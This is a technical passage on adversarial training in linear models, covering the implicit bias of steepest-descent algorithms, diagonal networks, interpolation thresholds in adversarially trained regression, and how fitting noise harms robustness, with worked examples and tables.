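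Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024), in *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*, determined the limit for the whole family. Their Theorem 4.3 concerns steepest descent in the $\ell_r$ norm with infinitely small steps and the exponential loss, which behaves like the logistic loss late in training. If some classifier fits all the perturbed training data, the robust margin relative to $\|w\|_r$ tends to its largest possible value. Equivalently, the direction of the weights tends to a solution of

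$$\min_w\|w\|_r\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\langle w,x_i\rangle-\epsilon\|w\|_*\ge1\text{ for every }i,$$

where $\|w\|_*$ is the dual norm of the attack.

The proof compares how much the loss falls with how far the weights travel. Let $\gamma_r$ be the largest robust margin relative to $\|w\|_r$, and call $y_i\langle w,x_i\rangle-\epsilon\|w\|_*$ the robust score of example $i$.

1. The loss $L$ is a sum of exponentials, one for each example, so the smallest robust score is at least $\log(1/L)$.
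2. Moving the weights a unit distance towards the best classifier raises every robust score by at least $\gamma_r$. Steepest descent lowers the loss at least as fast per unit of distance, so $\log(1/L)$ grows by at least $\gamma_r$ per unit travelled.
3. The distance travelled from zero is at least $\|w\|_r$. The smallest robust score divided by $\|w\|_r$ is therefore at least $\gamma_r$, and by definition it cannot be larger.

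A training set with one example shows how much the norm matters. Suppose the true label is the sign of the first coordinate, and the example is $(2,1)$ with label $+1$. For non-negative weights, an $\ell_\infty$ attack of size $\epsilon$ lowers the score to $(2-\epsilon)w_1+(1-\epsilon)w_2$. The three algorithms then converge to these directions:

| Algorithm | Norm | $\epsilon=0$ | $\epsilon=0.5$ | $\epsilon=1.5$ |
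|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate descent | $\ell_1$ | $(1,0)$ | $(1,0)$ | $(1,0)$ |
| Gradient descent | $\ell_2$ | $(2,1)$ | $(3,1)$ | $(1,0)$ |
| Sign descent | $\ell_\infty$ | $(1,1)$ | $(1,1)$ | $(1,0)$ |

On any data set, coordinate descent has the same limit with and without adversarial training against an $\ell_\infty$ attack. The $\ell_1$ norm is the dual of the $\ell_\infty$ norm, so the attack reduces every classifier's margin relative to $\|w\|_1$ by the same $\epsilon$ and leaves their ranking unchanged. The same is true of gradient descent under an $\ell_2$ attack, with the margin measured relative to $\|w\|_2$.

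For the other algorithms, as the attack gets larger, it matters more and the algorithm's own norm matters less. Tsilivis and colleagues show this by rewriting the problem as minimising $\|w\|_r+\lambda\|w\|_*$ while fitting the unperturbed examples, where $\lambda$ grows with $\epsilon$.

Every norm gives the same classifier at the largest attack for which the data are still separable. To fit the perturbed data, a classifier must have a margin relative to $\|w\|_*$ of at least $\epsilon$. As $\epsilon$ rises, fewer directions meet this condition, and at the largest possible $\epsilon$ only the classifier with the maximum dual-norm margin remains. Its robust margin is then zero in every norm. In the example above, the largest $\epsilon$ is 2, and the three algorithms already give the same classifier once $\epsilon$ exceeds 1.

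Once $\epsilon$ exceeds the largest value at which the data are still separable, the choice of algorithm no longer affects the solution. Li and colleagues proved that the training loss then has a single finite minimiser, which also minimises the ordinary loss plus an explicit penalty on the dual norm.

### Diagonal linear networks

Gradient descent can also minimise the $\ell_1$ norm if we write the linear model differently. A diagonal linear network gives coordinate $j$ the weight $w_j=a_j^2-b_j^2$, where $a_j$ and $b_j$ are trainable parameters. It can represent the same classifiers as an ordinary linear model, but gradient descent updates $a$ and $b$ instead of $w$.

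A theorem by Lyu and Zhu implies that adversarial training by gradient descent favours a small Euclidean norm of these parameters. For a positive weight $w_j$, the sum $a_j^2+b_j^2$ is smallest when $a_j^2=w_j$ and $b_j=0$. For a negative weight, the roles of $a_j$ and $b_j$ are exchanged. The minimum is $|w_j|$ in both cases. Summing over the coordinates gives $\|w\|_1$, so minimising the Euclidean norm of the parameters means minimising the $\ell_1$ norm of the weights.

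The training dynamics also favour a classifier with few large weights. Since the weight from $a_j$ is $a_j^2$, its rate of change is proportional to its current size, so large weights grow quickly while small ones barely move. The theorem guarantees convergence only to a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for a minimum, but Tsilivis and colleagues expect that one can prove convergence to the true minimum.

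### When the l1 norm helps

Earlier theory recommended limiting the norm dual to the attack's norm, which for $\ell_\infty$ attacks is the $\ell_1$ norm. Tsilivis and colleagues show that the better choice of norm also depends on how many coordinates the true rule uses and how many are non-zero in a typical input.

Their argument uses a bound on the robust risk, based on how well classifiers of limited norm can fit random labels on perturbed inputs. Scale the true weights so that their score is at least 1 in absolute value on every perturbed input. For an $\ell_\infty$ attack, the robust risk of the robust max-margin classifier in each norm is then, with high probability, at most

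$$\ell_1:\quad\frac{2}{\sqrt n}\Big(\max_i\|x_i\|_\infty\|w^*\|_1\sqrt{2\log(2d)}+\epsilon\|w^*\|_1\Big),$$
$$\ell_2:\quad\frac{2}{\sqrt n}\Big(\max_i\|x_i\|_2\|w^*\|_2+\epsilon\sqrt d\,\|w^*\|_2\Big),$$

plus a term that is the same for both. The main text of the paper prints a constant four times smaller, but the proof in its appendix supports only the one given here.

The $\ell_2$ bound contains the factor $\sqrt d$ only when there is an attack, because a classifier of Euclidean length 1 can have an $\ell_1$ norm as large as $\sqrt d$.

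The next table gives the values of the two brackets for 512 coordinates. The dense vector has 512 entries of size 1, and the sparse vector has 4 entries of size 1 and zeros elsewhere.

| True weights | Inputs | $\ell_1$ bracket | $\ell_2$ bracket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | Dense | $1906+512\epsilon$ | $512+512\epsilon$ |
| Sparse | Dense | $15+4\epsilon$ | $45+45\epsilon$ |
| Dense | Sparse | $1906+512\epsilon$ | $45+512\epsilon$ |
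| Sparse | Sparse | $15+4\epsilon$ | $4+45\epsilon$ |

If the true rule is sparse and the inputs are dense, the $\ell_1$ norm is better even without an attack, and an attack increases its advantage. If both are sparse, the $\ell_2$ norm has the smaller bound without an attack but loses its advantage once $\epsilon$ exceeds about 0.26. If both are dense, the $\ell_2$ bound is smaller by a logarithmic factor, and the difference matters less as $\epsilon$ grows.

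The $\ell_1$ norm is clearly worse when the true rule is dense and the inputs are sparse, even under an $\ell_\infty$ attack. Minimising it favours solutions with few non-zero weights, but the true weights are spread over all coordinates. The attack does not offset this disadvantage, because for dense true weights $\sqrt d\,\|w^*\|_2$ is the same size as $\|w^*\|_1$, and the attack adds the same amount to both bounds.

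The bounds are only a rough guide. They require every input to be at least some fixed distance from the true boundary, which is impossible for normally distributed inputs. They are also upper bounds, so the norm with the smaller bound may not have the smaller risk.

### Experiments with linear models

Tsilivis and colleagues tested these predictions on synthetic data with 512 coordinates. They first ran coordinate descent without an attack to find the largest separable $\epsilon$ for each training set. They then trained against smaller $\ell_\infty$ attacks, using gradient descent and coordinate descent on a linear model, and gradient descent on a diagonal network. For each of the three, they measured the generalisation gap, which is training accuracy minus test accuracy, both under the same attack.

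With dense inputs and a dense true rule, the three methods had similar gaps when there was no attack. Under attack and with few training examples, gradient descent on the linear model had a gap more than 20 percentage points larger than the other two methods did. The bounds in the table did not predict this, since they are slightly better for the $\ell_2$ norm here.

A likely reason is that the $\ell_1$ solution generally has at most as many non-zero weights as there are training examples. With 64 examples and weights of Euclidean length 1, its $\ell_1$ norm is at most 8, whereas a classifier of the same length with equal weights on all 512 coordinates has an $\ell_1$ norm of 22.6. The adversary can therefore change the score of the $\ell_1$ solution much less, even if the two classifiers are equally accurate on ordinary inputs. Because the limit of coordinate descent does not depend on the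 training attack, this advantage must come from the test attack and not from training on perturbed examples.

With a sparse true rule and dense inputs, coordinate descent and the diagonal network did better than gradient descent even without an attack, and their lead grew under attack. With a dense true rule and very sparse inputs, coordinate descent did not beat gradient descent even under attack, as the bounds predict. Averaged over training sets of 64 to 1,024 examples, the advantage of coordinate descent grew as $\epsilon$ rose from zero to a quarter of the largest value at which the data remain separable, but it has to vanish at that largest value because the solutions coincide there.

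Greater robustness can also come with lower accuracy on ordinary inputs. On dense data, with a training attack half the largest size at which the data remain separable, coordinate descent generalised better than gradient descent on attacked inputs but worse on ordinary ones.

### Experiments with neural networks

For neural networks, Tsilivis and colleagues compared gradient descent with sign descent instead of coordinate descent, because coordinate descent was hard to run for large attacks and changes only one parameter at a time. They trained networks with one hidden layer to tell the handwritten digits 2 and 7 apart in small random subsets of MNIST. Without an attack, the two algorithms generalised about equally well. With an $\ell_\infty$ attack of size 0.2, both reached 100% robust training accuracy, but sign descent's robust test accuracy was 4.11 percentage points higher on average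 over three runs.

Sign descent also avoided the robust overfitting that appeared with gradient descent. In robust overfitting, robust test error rises late in training while training error keeps falling. The researchers suggest that an algorithm's implicit bias may take effect mainly late in training and so cause or prevent this rise, but they did not test this separately.

The linear theory gives no reason to expect sign descent to do better. In a linear model, sign descent favours evenly spread weights, such as $(1,1)$ in the example above, which are the most vulnerable to an $\ell_\infty$ attack. But in a network, the algorithm's norm applies to the parameters of both layers, and its effect on the function the network computes is much harder to determine. The MNIST result is good evidence that the choice of algorithm matters more under attack, but it does not support the dual-norm rule.

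In convolutional networks trained on all ten digits, gradient descent instead had the higher robust accuracy. The difference between the algorithms generally grew with larger attacks and shrank with more training images. Changing the architecture can therefore reverse an algorithm's effect, much as using a diagonal network changes the norm that gradient descent minimises.

Larger experiments also show no consistent winner. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared SGD, AdamW and Muon. SGD is gradient descent on small random batches of data, and AdamW rescales the step for each parameter separately. Muon is a recent method that equalises the strength of each matrix update across directions, which makes it steepest descent in the spectral norm (*The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient*, 2026). The table gives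 the accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ attack at the best point of each run. The first two networks were trained on CIFAR-10 against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, and the third on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, against both $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ attacks.

| Network | SGD | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10, CIFAR-10 | 44.1% | 42.5% | 46.7% |
| Vision transformer ViT-B, CIFAR-10 | 31.0% | 12.1% | 30.4% |
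| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 22.2% | 7.6% | 19.0% |

Implicit bias is not the only cause of these differences. AdamW trained unstably on the transformer, and Yan and colleagues say that Muon needs more tuning on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 runs also used weight decay and lasted only 100 epochs, so they may have ended far from any limit. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026), which studies those limits without an attack, leaves open how they affect adversarial robustness.

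### Limits of the maximum l1-margin classifier

In linear models, fitting every training example still hurts generalisation when the norm that training minimises matches the attack. Coordinate descent under an $\ell_\infty$ attack converges to the maximum $\ell_1$-margin classifier. Stojanovic and colleagues proved that this classifier's standard risk on noise-free data shrinks only like $n^{-1/3}$. The best possible methods achieve a rate of order $s\log d/n$, where $s$ is the number of coordinates that the true rule uses.

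This result is consistent with the bound of Tsilivis and colleagues, in which the risk falls like $1/\sqrt n$ and the $\ell_1$ norm does well for sparse rules. Their bound assumes that inputs lie some distance from the true boundary, which rules out the examples that this classifier overfits to.

For 1,000 examples, 8,000 coordinates and a true rule that uses one coordinate, the leading term in the theorem of Stojanovic and colleagues gives a standard risk of about 5%. This figure is rough because the theorem's error term is of similar size. For the same numbers and an attack of 0.1, gradient descent gave 7% without a penalty and 1.7% with a very heavy ridge penalty. Changing the implicit norm to $\ell_1$ therefore seems to help much less than giving up the exact fit.

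Stopping slightly short of the maximum margin would not help much either, because the bounds of Stojanovic and colleagues hold for every classifier that fits the data with an $\ell_1$ margin close to the maximum.

If a constant share of the labels is wrong at random, the maximum $\ell_1$-margin classifier still fits them all, and the leading term of its risk is a constant times $1/\sqrt{\log(d/n)}$. This term tends to zero as $d/n$ grows, so the overfitting is formally benign, but the decrease is extremely slow. Halving the risk requires raising $d/n$ to its fourth power, for example from 10 to 10,000. Doubling both $n$ and $d$ does not change the leading term. Penalised classifiers that maximise the average margin under an $\ell_1$ constraint achieve a rate of order $s\log d/\sqrt n$ on such data, so they benefit from more examples.

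### Penalising the dual norm explicitly

An explicit penalty lets us choose the norm and the closeness of the fit separately. In their work on the geometry of regularisation, Vilucchio and colleagues compared penalties on the $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_3$ norms in adversarial training against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, tuning the strength of each penalty for the lowest error.

The $\ell_1$ penalty performed best when training examples were scarce. Its advantage came from a lower boundary error, the share of inputs that the classifier gets right until the adversary perturbs them. As $n/d$ tends to zero, this error vanishes for the $\ell_1$ penalty but not for the other two. Sparsity probably explains this, as in the experiments with coordinate descent.

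With as many examples as coordinates, Vilucchio and colleagues penalised $\sum_j|w_j|^r$ and found that the best $r$ moved smoothly from 2 (the ridge penalty) without an attack to 1 (the dual norm) under a strong one. For intermediate attacks, a value between 1 and 2 gave a lower robust risk than either.

The same paper also covers attacks that can change some features more than others. If an adversary can move one feature twice as far as the rest, the weight on that feature counts double in the dual norm. In simulations, penalising this norm gave the lowest robust error, and its advantage over other penalties grew with the strength of the attack.

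This advice can fail when the attack concentrates on the signal, as in the model of Clarysse and colleagues. The matching penalty in that model is on $|w_1|$, the size of the only useful weight, so it would cause the same problem as adversarial training does on those data.

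## Adversarial training in linear regression

Adversarial training can still fit a linear regression model exactly to its training data. If the training attack is smaller than a threshold that depends on the data, training returns the minimum-norm interpolator, as it would without an attack. The training perturbations in this section are again inconsistent.

### The robust squared loss

An $\ell_2$ attack of size $\epsilon$ can push each prediction away from its response by a further $\epsilon\|w\|_2$. With $r_i=y_i-\langle w,x_i\rangle$ for the error on example $i$, the training loss is therefore

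$$\frac1n\sum_i\big(|r_i|+\epsilon\|w\|_2\big)^2=\frac1n\sum_i r_i^2+\epsilon^2\|w\|_2^2+2\epsilon\|w\|_2\,\frac1n\sum_i|r_i|.$$

The first term is the ordinary squared error and the second is a ridge penalty with $\lambda=\epsilon^2$. The third, the cross term, multiplies the length of the weights by the mean absolute error.

The weights that minimise this loss can fit the data exactly, even though for any $\epsilon>0$ the loss is positive unless every response is zero. Donhauser and colleagues conclude instead that inconsistent adversarial training prevents interpolation and acts much like a ridge penalty, because zero loss would take both a perfect fit and zero weights.

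Let there be one training example, with $x=y=1$, and a single weight $t$. The adversarial loss is $(|1-t|+\epsilon|t|)^2$, and between $t=0$ and $t=1$ the expression inside the square is the line $1-(1-\epsilon)t$. For $\epsilon<1$ the line slopes down, so the minimum is at $t=1$, where the fit is exact and the loss is $\epsilon^2$. For $\epsilon>1$ the line slopes up and the minimum jumps to $t=0$. A ridge penalty instead gives $t=1/(1+\lambda)$, which does not fit the response exactly for any positive $\lambda$.

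The difference comes from the cross term. Missing a response by a small amount $r$ allows smaller weights, which reduces the penalty in proportion to $r$. The squared error adds only $r^2$, so with a ridge penalty a small miss always lowers the objective. The cross term adds an amount proportional to $|r|$, which outweighs the reduction when the attack is small.

### The threshold

In *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, Ribeiro, Zachariah and colleagues proved that such a threshold exists whenever some weights fit the data exactly and the inputs are linearly independent. Let $N$ be the norm of the minimum-norm interpolator, and let $\alpha_i$ be the rate at which this norm falls as the model is allowed to miss response $i$. For small errors $r_i$, the loss changes by about

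$$2\epsilon N\sum_i\Big(\frac{|r_i|}{n}-\epsilon\,\alpha_i r_i\Big).$$

No choice of errors makes this negative if $\epsilon|\alpha_i|\le 1/n$ for every example. The loss is convex, so the interpolator is then a global minimiser. The threshold is

$$\bar\epsilon=\frac{1}{n\max_i|\alpha_i|}.$$

The same formula holds for other attacks if $N$ is the dual norm of the weights. Under an $\ell_\infty$ attack, training below the threshold returns the interpolator with the smallest $\ell_1$ norm.

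Ribeiro, Zachariah and colleagues checked the formula on five kinds of data, including random features and wheat genomes. In one test with 60 examples and 200 normally distributed features, the training error dropped abruptly to zero at the predicted attack size, but with ridge regression and the lasso (an $\ell_1$ penalty on the weights) it approached zero gradually. *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (2022) had already linked adversarial training to minimum-norm interpolators.

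For noise-free data with independent standard normal coordinates, the $\alpha_i$ behave like normal draws with standard deviation $1/\sqrt{n(d-n)}$. The $\ell_2$ threshold is then about $\sqrt{d/n-1}$ divided by the largest absolute value among $n$ standard normal draws. With 1,000 examples, this value is typically about 3.4, so the threshold is about 0.3 at $d/n=2$ and 0.8 at $d/n=8$.

Donhauser and colleagues tested their regression models against attacks of size 0.4. With 1,000 noise-free examples, training against attacks of that size would still have produced the minimum-norm interpolator once $d/n$ exceeded about 3. Their Theorem 3.1 therefore also describes the adversarially trained model at those ratios. At $d/n=8$, the theorem gives a robust risk of 1.09, which is worse than always predicting 0.

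### Above the threshold

The example with the largest $|\alpha_i|$ alone sets the threshold. Just above the threshold, the model still fits all but a few responses exactly. The next table shows how this changes with the size of the training attack, at $d/n=2$ and with a test attack of size 0.4. The figures are limits for large noise-free data sets, calculated from the conditions for a minimum of the loss.

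| Training attack | Responses fitted exactly | Standard risk | Robust risk, consistent | Robust risk, any direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.500 | 0.766 | 0.899 |
| 0.4 | 99% | 0.500 | 0.765 | 0.898 |
| 0.65 | 86% | 0.503 | 0.758 | 0.885 |
| 0.9 | 68% | 0.520 | 0.754 | 0.863 |
| 1.15 | 48% | 0.562 | 0.768 | 0.855 |
| 2.2 | 0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Training against the test attack has almost no effect on the robust risk. To lower the risk noticeably, the training attack has to be about twice as large as the test attack for consistent perturbations and nearly three times as large for perturbations in any direction. Even then, the best consistent risk is slightly above the 0.746 achieved with the best ridge penalty. At $d/n=8$, a training attack of 2.1 lowers the consistent risk only from 1.09 to about 1.07.

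The standard risk never falls below that of the interpolator, for the same reason as in ridge regression. The solution again lies in the span of the training inputs, because any component of the weights orthogonal to those inputs would increase the norm without changing any training error.

A high threshold does not by itself make an interpolator robust. Ribeiro, Zachariah and colleagues found that the threshold usually rises with the number of features. They also bound how much a test attack adds to the root-mean-square error. Their bound is the size of the test attack times the square root of the training loss at the threshold, divided by the threshold $\bar\epsilon$. That square root equals $\bar\epsilon N$, so the threshold cancels and the bound is the size of the test attack times $N$.

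In the noise-free example, raising $d/n$ from 2 to 8 reduces the amount an attack in any direction adds to the root-mean-square error from 0.24 to 0.12. But the robust risk rises from 0.90 to 1.11 because the model has learned less of the true rule.

### Ridge regression, the lasso and the square-root lasso

When the attack is large enough to leave sizeable errors, adversarial training can give exactly the same solutions as ridge regression or the lasso. Suppose every response is positive, every coordinate of the inputs averages to zero over the training set, and the weights are so small that no prediction exceeds its response. Every error is then positive, and the predictions average to zero, so the mean absolute error is the mean response $\bar y$, whatever the weights. The loss becomes

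$$\frac1n\sum_i r_i^2+2\epsilon\bar y\,\|w\|_*+\epsilon^2\|w\|_*^2,$$

where $\|w\|_*$ is the dual norm. This is squared error plus an increasing function of a norm. Its minimiser is therefore a lasso solution for an $\ell_\infty$ attack and a ridge solution for an $\ell_2$ attack, each with some penalty $\lambda$ that depends on the data.

Ribeiro, Zachariah and colleagues compared adversarial training with the lasso and ridge regression on medical records of 442 diabetes patients, with ten variables each. As the attack size or penalty varied, the weights from $\ell_\infty$ adversarial training were almost indistinguishable from the lasso's. The weights from $\ell_2$ adversarial training resembled those from ridge regression, except that they all became exactly zero for large attacks. This happens when $\epsilon$ is at least $\|X^\top y\|/\|y\|_1$, where $\|X^\top y\|$ is measured in the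 attack's norm. A finite ridge penalty sets all the weights to zero only if $X^\top y = 0$.

The square-root lasso minimises the root-mean-square training error plus $\lambda\|w\|_1$. Like adversarial training, it protects against a worst-case perturbation of the training inputs. However, the limit on the perturbation applies to the total change in each feature across all examples, rather than to the change in each example.

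Both methods have a practical advantage over the lasso when the responses are noisy. The usual guarantee for the lasso requires a penalty proportional to the size of the noise, which is rarely known. For $\ell_\infty$ adversarial training, the corresponding condition is

$$\epsilon>\frac{3\|X^\top\xi\|_\infty}{\|\xi\|_1},$$

where $\xi$ is the vector of noise in the responses. Doubling the noise doubles both the numerator and the denominator, so the required attack size stays the same. With normal noise, bounded inputs and enough examples, this attack size is above the interpolation threshold. Anyone who follows the guarantee therefore does get regularisation, but noise-free data give no such guidance because the ratio is then undefined.

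### Choosing the attack size by cross-validation

Cross-validation can tune the size of the training attack, as it does a ridge penalty. All sizes below the threshold give the same model and therefore the same score, so a search limited to small attacks would wrongly suggest that attack size does not matter. The threshold also varies slightly between training subsets.

As with a ridge penalty on noise-free data, one has to attack the held-out examples too. Attacking them in any direction requires no knowledge of the true weights and gives an estimate of the last column of the table. The values in that column are lowest for a training attack of about 1.15. Ribeiro, Zachariah and colleagues also found in their experiments that the best training attack is not always the same size as the test attack.

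In their wheat experiment, they predicted a plant trait from genetic features. With 1,000 features, $\ell_\infty$ adversarial training and the lasso, both tuned by grid search, had clearly lower ordinary test error than the minimum-$\ell_1$-norm interpolator. The three methods' test errors became similar as the number of features grew. The researchers also set the attack size without a search, by replacing the unknown noise in the ratio above with random normal numbers. Adversarial training with this attack size performed about as well as a lasso tuned by five-fold cross-validation.

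Searching over attack sizes can be slow. *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* notes that fast algorithms can compute the lasso's solutions for all penalties at once, but that adversarial training had no comparable algorithms yet.

### Exact limits for noisy responses

*Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* (Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani, 2020) derives the exact risks of $\ell_2$ adversarial training when $n$ and $d$ grow in proportion. It uses the convex Gaussian minimax theorem to reduce the training problem to an optimisation over five numbers. Donhauser and colleagues later used the same theorem for classification.

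In their main examples, the noise in the responses is as strong as the signal. In the overparameterised case, with fewer examples than coordinates, small and moderate training attacks lowered the standard risk, most steeply when $d/n$ was close to 1. This improvement must come from fitting less of the noise, because adversarial training does not lower the standard risk on noise-free data of this kind. With ten examples per coordinate, the standard risk was almost flat for very small attacks and then rose quickly.

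Javanmard and colleagues also plotted the standard risk against $d/n$ and found that the double-descent peak moves to higher ratios as the training attack grows. The threshold may explain this shift, because even a small attack prevents an exact fit near $d/n=1$. A model trained against a larger attack therefore needs more coordinates per example before it can nearly interpolate.

With unlimited data, the best compromises between standard and robust risk are all scaled-down copies of the true weights. Javanmard and colleagues proved that adversarial training with a suitable training attack reaches each of them as the number of examples per coordinate grows. A trade-off between the two risks therefore remains even with plentiful data, if the test attack can move inputs in any direction.

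### When the test attack uses another norm

Adding features can make an interpolator more or less robust, depending on the norm of the attack. Ribeiro and Schön derived conditions under which the error under attack grows to infinity as features are added, while the ordinary test error goes to zero. This can happen when the interpolator has the smallest $\ell_2$ norm and the test attack is $\ell_\infty$, because weights spread over many features can have a small $\ell_2$ norm and a large $\ell_1$ norm.

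Training against a small $\ell_2$ attack returns the same interpolator, so it does not help here. Training against a small $\ell_\infty$ attack instead selects the minimum-$\ell_1$-norm interpolator, which can recover a sparse true rule exactly from enough noise-free examples. The adversarial objective can therefore improve robustness even below its threshold, by selecting a different exact fit.

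### Training with stochastic gradient descent

*Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (Sabelli, 2026) analyses how the weights change during stochastic gradient descent. Each step uses one fresh example, so the model never has a fixed training set to interpolate.

Let $e$ be the root-mean-square error on fresh inputs and $c=\epsilon\sqrt{2/\pi}$. For normally distributed inputs, the expected loss is $e^2+2c\,e\|w\|_2+\epsilon^2\|w\|_2^2$. Its gradient points in the same direction as that of ridge regression with the penalty

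$$\lambda_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\epsilon^2+c\,e/\|w\|_2}{1+c\,\|w\|_2/e},$$

while the step size is multiplied by $1+c\|w\|_2/e$. Adversarial training thus behaves like ridge regression with a penalty that changes during training. At $\epsilon=0.4$, the penalty is about 3.2 when the weights have length 0.1 and the error is 1. It falls to about 0.05 when the length is 1 and the error is 0.1. As the fit improves, the penalty fades, whereas an ordinary ridge penalty stays fixed.

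With noise-free data and very small steps, the result of training depends on where the attack size falls relative to two thresholds. Below the lower threshold, training recovers the true weights. Between the two, it gives a ridge solution, and above the higher one, the weights go to zero. For inputs with equal variance in every direction, the thresholds are 0.80 and 1.25, the same values that Scetbon and Dohmatob's formula gives for unlimited data.

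Low-variance directions can make the first size much smaller. If the true weights are split equally between one direction with variance 1 and another with variance 0.01, Sabelli's formula gives a first size of about 0.11. Above that size, training shrinks the weight in the low-variance direction most, because shrinking it reduces the norm as much as shrinking the other weight would, but reduces accuracy less.

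The step size also affects the amount of regularisation. In ordinary noise-free regression, the gradient on every example is zero at the true weights, so training with a constant step size can reach them. In adversarial training, each example still has a positive loss and generally a non-zero gradient at the true weights, so the updates keep moving them. Sabelli proved that no constant step size guarantees steady progress towards the minimiser.

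If the ratio of $\|w\|_2$ to $e$ stabilises, as it did in Sabelli's simulations, the weights end up fluctuating around a ridge solution with a positive penalty. This happens even when the true weights minimise the expected loss, and the penalty disappears only as the step size goes to zero. Training on a fixed data set can behave differently, because an interpolator may then minimise the loss. The errors on the unperturbed training examples after convergence show whether this has happened. If they are all zero, the attack has not regularised the fit, and only a larger attack or a separate penalty will.

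## Minimum-norm regression that fits noisy responses

When the responses are noisy, the minimum-norm interpolator can predict unperturbed inputs almost perfectly while its robust risk grows without limit. Hao and Zhang (2024) proved this for linear regression in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*. They train on unperturbed inputs, but at test time an adversary may add any perturbation of Euclidean length at most $\epsilon$. Both the standard and robust risks compare the prediction with the response before noise is added.

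### Fitting noise with a million weak features

Suppose the response is a single strong feature of variance 1 plus noise of variance $\sigma^2=0.1$. The inputs also contain a million weak features that have no effect on the response. Each has a variance of one millionth, so their total variance is 1. There are 1,000 training examples.

The weak part of each training input has length about 1, and the weak parts of different inputs are nearly orthogonal. They therefore allow the model to correct its error on one example with almost no effect on the others. The minimum-norm interpolator gives the strong feature almost exactly the right weight. This leaves an error $e_i$ on each example, which is nearly all noise, and the interpolator removes it by adding $e_i$ times the weak part of input $i$ to the weights. Since these additions are nearly orthogonal, their squared lengths add up:

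$$\|w_{\text{weak}}\|_2^2\approx\sum_i e_i^2\approx 1{,}000\times0.1=100.$$

On a new input, the weak features contribute $100\times10^{-6}=0.0001$ to the standard risk. The noise also slightly distorts the weight on the strong feature, which adds another 0.0001, but a regression on the strong feature alone would have that error too. Fitting the noise exactly therefore adds very little error on ordinary inputs.

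The length of the weights directly affects how far an adversary can move the prediction. With $\epsilon=0.1$, an adversary can move it by $0.1\times10=1$, which adds about 1 to the robust risk. This requires changing each weak feature by only about 0.0001, a tenth of that feature's standard deviation. A random perturbation of the same length would typically move the prediction by only 0.001. The adversary has a larger effect because it lines up its changes to all million weak features with the weights, while the weak features in random perturbations and fresh inputs rarely line up that way.

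The interpolator is nearly perfect on ordinary inputs, but its robust risk under a small attack is 1.03, slightly higher than the risk of 1 for a model that always predicts 0. The true weights have a robust risk of 0.01.

### Effective ranks

Bartlett and colleagues describe the inputs that make overfitting benign by two effective ranks. Let $\mu_1\ge\mu_2\ge\dots$ be the variances of the inputs along the eigenvectors of their covariance matrix. After setting aside the $k$ strongest directions, define

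$$r_k=\frac{\sum_{i>k}\mu_i}{\mu_{k+1}},\qquad R_k=\frac{\big(\sum_{i>k}\mu_i\big)^2}{\sum_{i>k}\mu_i^2}.$$

Both $r_k$ and $R_k$ measure how many directions share the remaining variance. They equal $m$ when $m$ directions share it equally, and they are small when a few directions dominate. The value of $r_k$ is never larger than $R_k$. For example, variances of 4, 1 and 1 give $r_0=1.5$ and $R_0=2$.

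Let $k^*$ be the smallest $k$ for which $r_k$ is at least a constant times $n$. The first $k^*$ directions are the strong ones, and the rest form a tail in which no single direction stands out. Up to a constant factor, noise then adds

$$\sigma^2\Big(\frac{k^*}{n}+\frac{n}{R_{k^*}}\Big)$$

to the standard risk. The first term is the ordinary cost of estimating $k^*$ weights from $n$ examples, and the second is the cost of storing the noise in the tail. In the example, $r_0$ is only 2, but $r_1$ and $R_1$ are both a million. This gives $k^*=1$ and the two contributions of 0.0001 found above.

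Even with few strong directions and a long tail, the minimum-norm fit can predict badly, because the tail acts like a ridge penalty on the strong directions. The penalty's strength is the total tail variance, $T=\sum_{i>k^*}\mu_i$. This total must be small compared with $n$ times the variance of the strong directions, or the penalty shrinks the signal too much.

Such inputs are fairly special. Bartlett and colleagues found that when the covariance is fixed and infinite-dimensional, with variances that fall like $k^{-\alpha}\log^{-\beta}k$, overfitting is benign only for $\alpha=1$ and $\beta>1$. It is benign for many more covariances when the number of dimensions is finite but grows faster than $n$. A small, equal variance in every direction can then provide the tail, as in the example.

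### Theorem 1

The robust risk depends on the length of the weights through two simple bounds. For any linear model, averaging over the noise,

$$\epsilon^2\,\mathbb E\|w\|_2^2+R(w)\ \le\ R_\epsilon(w)\ \le\ 2\big(\epsilon^2\,\mathbb E\|w\|_2^2+R(w)\big).$$

When the standard risk is close to zero, the robust risk depends mainly on the norm. Hao and Zhang show that, under the benign conditions, the squared norm of the minimum-norm interpolator is at least a constant times $n\sigma^2/T$. The calculation for the example is a special case with $T=1$ and $n\sigma^2/T=100$.

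Their Theorem 1 assumes the benign conditions and noise much larger than $T/n$. Under these assumptions, as $n$ grows, the standard risk of the interpolator tends to zero in probability, while $R_\epsilon/\epsilon^2$ tends to infinity for every $\epsilon>0$. The interpolator's norm grows because each new example adds more noise to fit. Ribeiro and Schön had already traced a diverging error under attack to a growing norm, but in their analysis the norm grows with the number of features.

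More data can therefore make the model less robust. The following table extends the example to other sample sizes, with $n^2$ weak features of total variance 1 and an attack of size 0.1. The true weights have a robust risk of 0.01 in every row.

| Examples | Weak features | Squared norm of weights | Standard risk | Robust risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 thousand | 11 | 0.002 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 1 million | 101 | 0.0002 | 1.03 |
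| 10,000 | 100 million | 1,001 | 0.00002 | 10.03 |

A larger tail variance would keep the norm of the weights small, but it would also shrink the weight on the strong feature. With $T=1{,}000$ instead of 1, fitting the noise of 1,000 examples would add only 0.1 to the squared norm, but the interpolator would halve the weight on the strong feature and the standard risk would rise to about 0.25. Overfitting is benign only if $n/T$ is large, and at a fixed noise level a large $n/T$ also makes the norm large.

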